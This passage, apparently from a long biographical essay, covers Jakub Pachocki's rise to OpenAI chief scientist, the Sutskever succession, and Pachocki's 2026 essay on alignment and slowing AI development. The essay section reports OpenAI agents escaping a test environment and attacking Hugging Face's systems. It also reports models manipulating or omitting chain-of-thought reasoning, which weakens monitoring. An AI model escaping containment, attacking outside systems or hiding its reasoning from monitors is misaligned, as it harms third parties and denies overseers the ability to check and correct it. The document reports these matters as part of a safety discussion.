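The trial produced much more testimony about Altman's character, but apparently little or nothing about the promotion. Before it began, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Toner and McCauley, as Sources reported in *20 revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit*. In recorded testimony, Murati said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial,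 former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever had alleged very similar behavior toward himself and Pachocki, and had named Murati as another victim of the same episode. But she was describing a general habit, and the press reports of her testimony do not connect it to Pachocki.

Swift (2026) reported that on 7 May the jury heard from two former directors and a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, one of whom described "a toxic culture of lying". Five days later, Altman told the court that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. The jury had to decide whether Altman and OpenAI had wronged Musk, so its verdict could not settle why the directors had fired Altman.

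## Pachocki as Sutskever's successor

Pachocki apparently began doing Sutskever's job months before he succeeded him as chief scientist. Sutskever kept the title for about six months after Altman's return in November 2023, but he reportedly stayed away from the office. *OpenAI’s chief scientist departs months after failed Altman ouster* (Moon, 2024) cites reports that Pachocki, then still director of research, had assumed Sutskever's responsibilities.

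### The handover in May 2024

On 14 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Pachocki would succeed him. In a message to staff, Altman called Sutskever "easily one of the greatest minds of our generation" and a dear friend, and said OpenAI would not be what it was without him. He used the same phrase about Pachocki, and said Pachocki had run many of the company's most important projects and would lead it to "rapid and safe progress". The matching praise was tactful, since the two men's relative rank had caused tension the previous autumn.

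When he left, Sutskever wrote on X that OpenAI's trajectory had been "nothing short of miraculous" and that he was confident it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". He endorsed its leaders by name: Altman, Brockman, Murati and Pachocki (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). The post is weak evidence that he had dropped his objections to Altman or accepted Pachocki as his successor, because people rarely attack an employer on the way out and Sutskever still owned a stake in the company. Half a year earlier he had told the independent directors that Altman's behaviour made a safe AGI less likely, and he did not take that back when lawyers questioned him in 2025.

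In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified that he left OpenAI because "ultimately" he had "a big new vision" that "felt more suitable for a new company". He announced that company, Safe Superintelligence, in 2024 and said its purpose was "a new and different kind of research". The word "ultimately" leaves room for other reasons, but Musk's lawyer didn't follow up and next asked about his shares.

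Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, left within hours, announcing only "I resigned." Two other safety researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had already quit that year. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after giving it four years to solve its problem. So Pachocki became chief scientist just as the company stopped having a separate group for the long-term dangers that had concerned Sutskever.

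### The attempt to bring Sutskever back

In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had tried to get Sutskever back soon after he left. Murati and Brockman told him that the company might collapse without him, and Altman also went to see him. Sutskever was seriously considering returning when Brockman called to withdraw the offer. According to the Journal, executives had struggled to decide what his role would be and how he would work alongside other researchers, including his successor as chief scientist.

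If that is right, OpenAI had the same problem as in 2023, with two eminent scientists and one top scientific post, and this time its executives gave up on finding a place for both. The report does not show that Pachocki objected to Sutskever's return, or that Sutskever demanded his old title. The timing is at least consistent with Sutskever's testimony in October 2025 that he had last spoken to Brockman "maybe a year and a quarter ago", or around the summer of 2024. If Sutskever was willing to return within weeks of leaving, he perhaps did not yet have a firm plan to pursue his new vision elsewhere.

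### Research under Pachocki

The main product of Pachocki's time as chief scientist is the reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in written steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and is rewarded for the successful attempts. The company released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024, four months after his appointment.

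The research began much earlier. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) dated the first convincing results to mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. He and "Szymon", presumably Szymon Sidor, spent the night of those results at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime. The results came some months before Altman promoted him, and may be among the breakthroughs Scott had in mind when he explained the promotion to his Microsoft colleagues.

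Pachocki leads research with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Pachocki sets the research roadmap and Chen manages the teams. OpenAI had no such clear public division of duties among Sutskever, Pachocki and Murati in 2023.

The roadmap's goal is now an AI system that can do AI research itself. According to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, Pachocki presented the plan on a livestream with Altman in autumn 2025, and the first target was an "AI research intern" by September 2026. The next target, due in March 2028, is an automated researcher that can set its own questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had reached the first target by its own measures. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under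 human direction.

OpenAI published figures with the announcement. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, and its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on them. In more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, a person had stepped in at least once, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. This fits the definition of an intern quite well, but it is far from a system that chooses its own research questions. OpenAI still had 18 months to build such a system when it published the figures.

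### "An Alien Mind" and the case for slowing down

Pachocki sounded impatient earlier in 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. He told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and that they should expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, and Willison (2026) noted that Sutskever also signed.

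The two positions are compatible, since expecting very large improvements soon gives a scientist more reason to want a way to slow them down. Pachocki made roughly that argument in *An Alien Mind*, which he published on 6 September 2026.

Pachocki started from the claim that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times, which produces a system whose inner workings they can study only piecemeal, much as neuroscientists study a brain. They cannot assume that it holds human principles. He distinguished goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what it is asked, from value alignment, which is whether it acts decently when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. It is also harder, because a smarter system encounters situations less and less like those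 in its training.

Pachocki described two ways of training for alignment, each with a weakness. Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, but the model may not behave well in situations the training did not cover. He gave the example of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. Developers can instead build on the good behaviour a model has learned from text, but if they then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to adjust its well-meaning thoughts to fit whatever achieves the goal.

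Since neither method is reliable, a developer has to be able to check what a model is doing. OpenAI has mainly tried to do this by reading the model's chain of thought. The company rewards a model for its results but tries not to reward or punish its reasoning, so training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki wrote that this check is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out any reasoning.

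He therefore concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He wanted governments to turn the companies' own safety policies into requirements, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. Meanwhile, OpenAI would direct its increasingly automated research at the alignment problem and would hold back its own scaling "as needed".

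Altman reposted the essay and called it important. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, pointed out that it appeared the same day OpenAI published the figures on its accelerating research, and three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Kahn found part of the argument circular, because Pachocki's best reason for building much smarter models quickly was to defend against other dangerous AI. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We must not let Silicon Valley's 'AI brake' talk scare us"), similarly objected that with the automated researcher, OpenAI would be using one system it does not understand to solve the problem of not understanding such systems. The commentary also urged China to keep its own pace, arguing that a slowdown would stop those behind from ever catching up, and Pachocki's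 international proposal would meet similar resistance.

The charge of contradiction is only partly right. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was focusing on self-improving AI because this was "the only way to remain at the frontier", and that he did not think greatly accelerating the research was the right collective choice. It is consistent to want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. But that position gives a company a reason to keep racing until there is an agreement, and it lets OpenAI judge for itself when holding back is "needed". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a post also titled *An Alien Mind*, praised the warning but observed that OpenAI was hardly trying to steer away from self-improving AI. Pachocki himself had written that the company gave mathematics less priority because it felt it was urgent to work on self-improvement and automated alignment research.

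OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models later that September, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". The company therefore kept its promise to hold back to some extent, but Pachocki was asking for much more than a short pause by one company.

In November he proposed a way to decide where companies should stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quoted his case for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare developers and set shared safety limits. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next. Over *N* fragments,

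loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, roughly as if the model went from choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments to choosing among 2.1. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would not pass a first limit on this scale until their monitoring reached a concrete milestone.

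Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that the companies' loss scales are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own code. He also warned that capping this early stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. By his figures, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference comes from the kind of training Pachocki helped to develop, so Pachocki's proposed limit could miss the kind of progress he is best known for.

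Pachocki was still OpenAI's chief scientist on 7 December 2026, when MIT Technology Review published an interview in which he said, "We must establish a stopping point." According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026), he told the magazine that his biggest concern was an arms race, and that a company that slowed down alone would risk handing control of the technology to one that did not.

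### The promotion in hindsight

Reasoning models turned out to be very important, and they are good evidence of Pachocki's ability. If the first results did come in mid-2023, Altman already had some of that evidence when he changed the two men's ranks. But their success doesn't settle whether he was right to promote Pachocki, because nobody can know how OpenAI's research would have gone with Sutskever still in charge. The credit is also hard to divide. The Information reported in November 2023 that Sutskever had led an advance on which Pachocki and Sidor then built.

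In October 2023, neither Altman nor Sutskever could know what o1 would achieve a year later. Its success is therefore not evidence of whether Altman was candid about the promotion, or whether Sutskever sincerely believed that Altman was not.

Pachocki's later caution might seem to count against the safety reading of the rift, in which Altman shifted authority from a scientist who feared the technology to one who was pushing it forward. By 2026 Pachocki was issuing warnings of his own, and he and Sutskever had signed the same letter. Perhaps they never disagreed much about the danger. Pachocki's account of that night in 2023 also suggests this, since he recalled "wondering how to alert people" to what was coming.

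But he wrote that three years later, after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company, and he may have become much more worried in between. There is no record of what he told Sutskever at the time. They could also have agreed about the danger and disagreed about the response. Even in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki defended working towards self-improving AI in order to stay at the frontier, and a colleague as worried as Sutskever could have objected to that. The safety reading depends on how Sutskever saw Pachocki's work in the autumn of 2023, because he could have acted on that view even if it was wrong.
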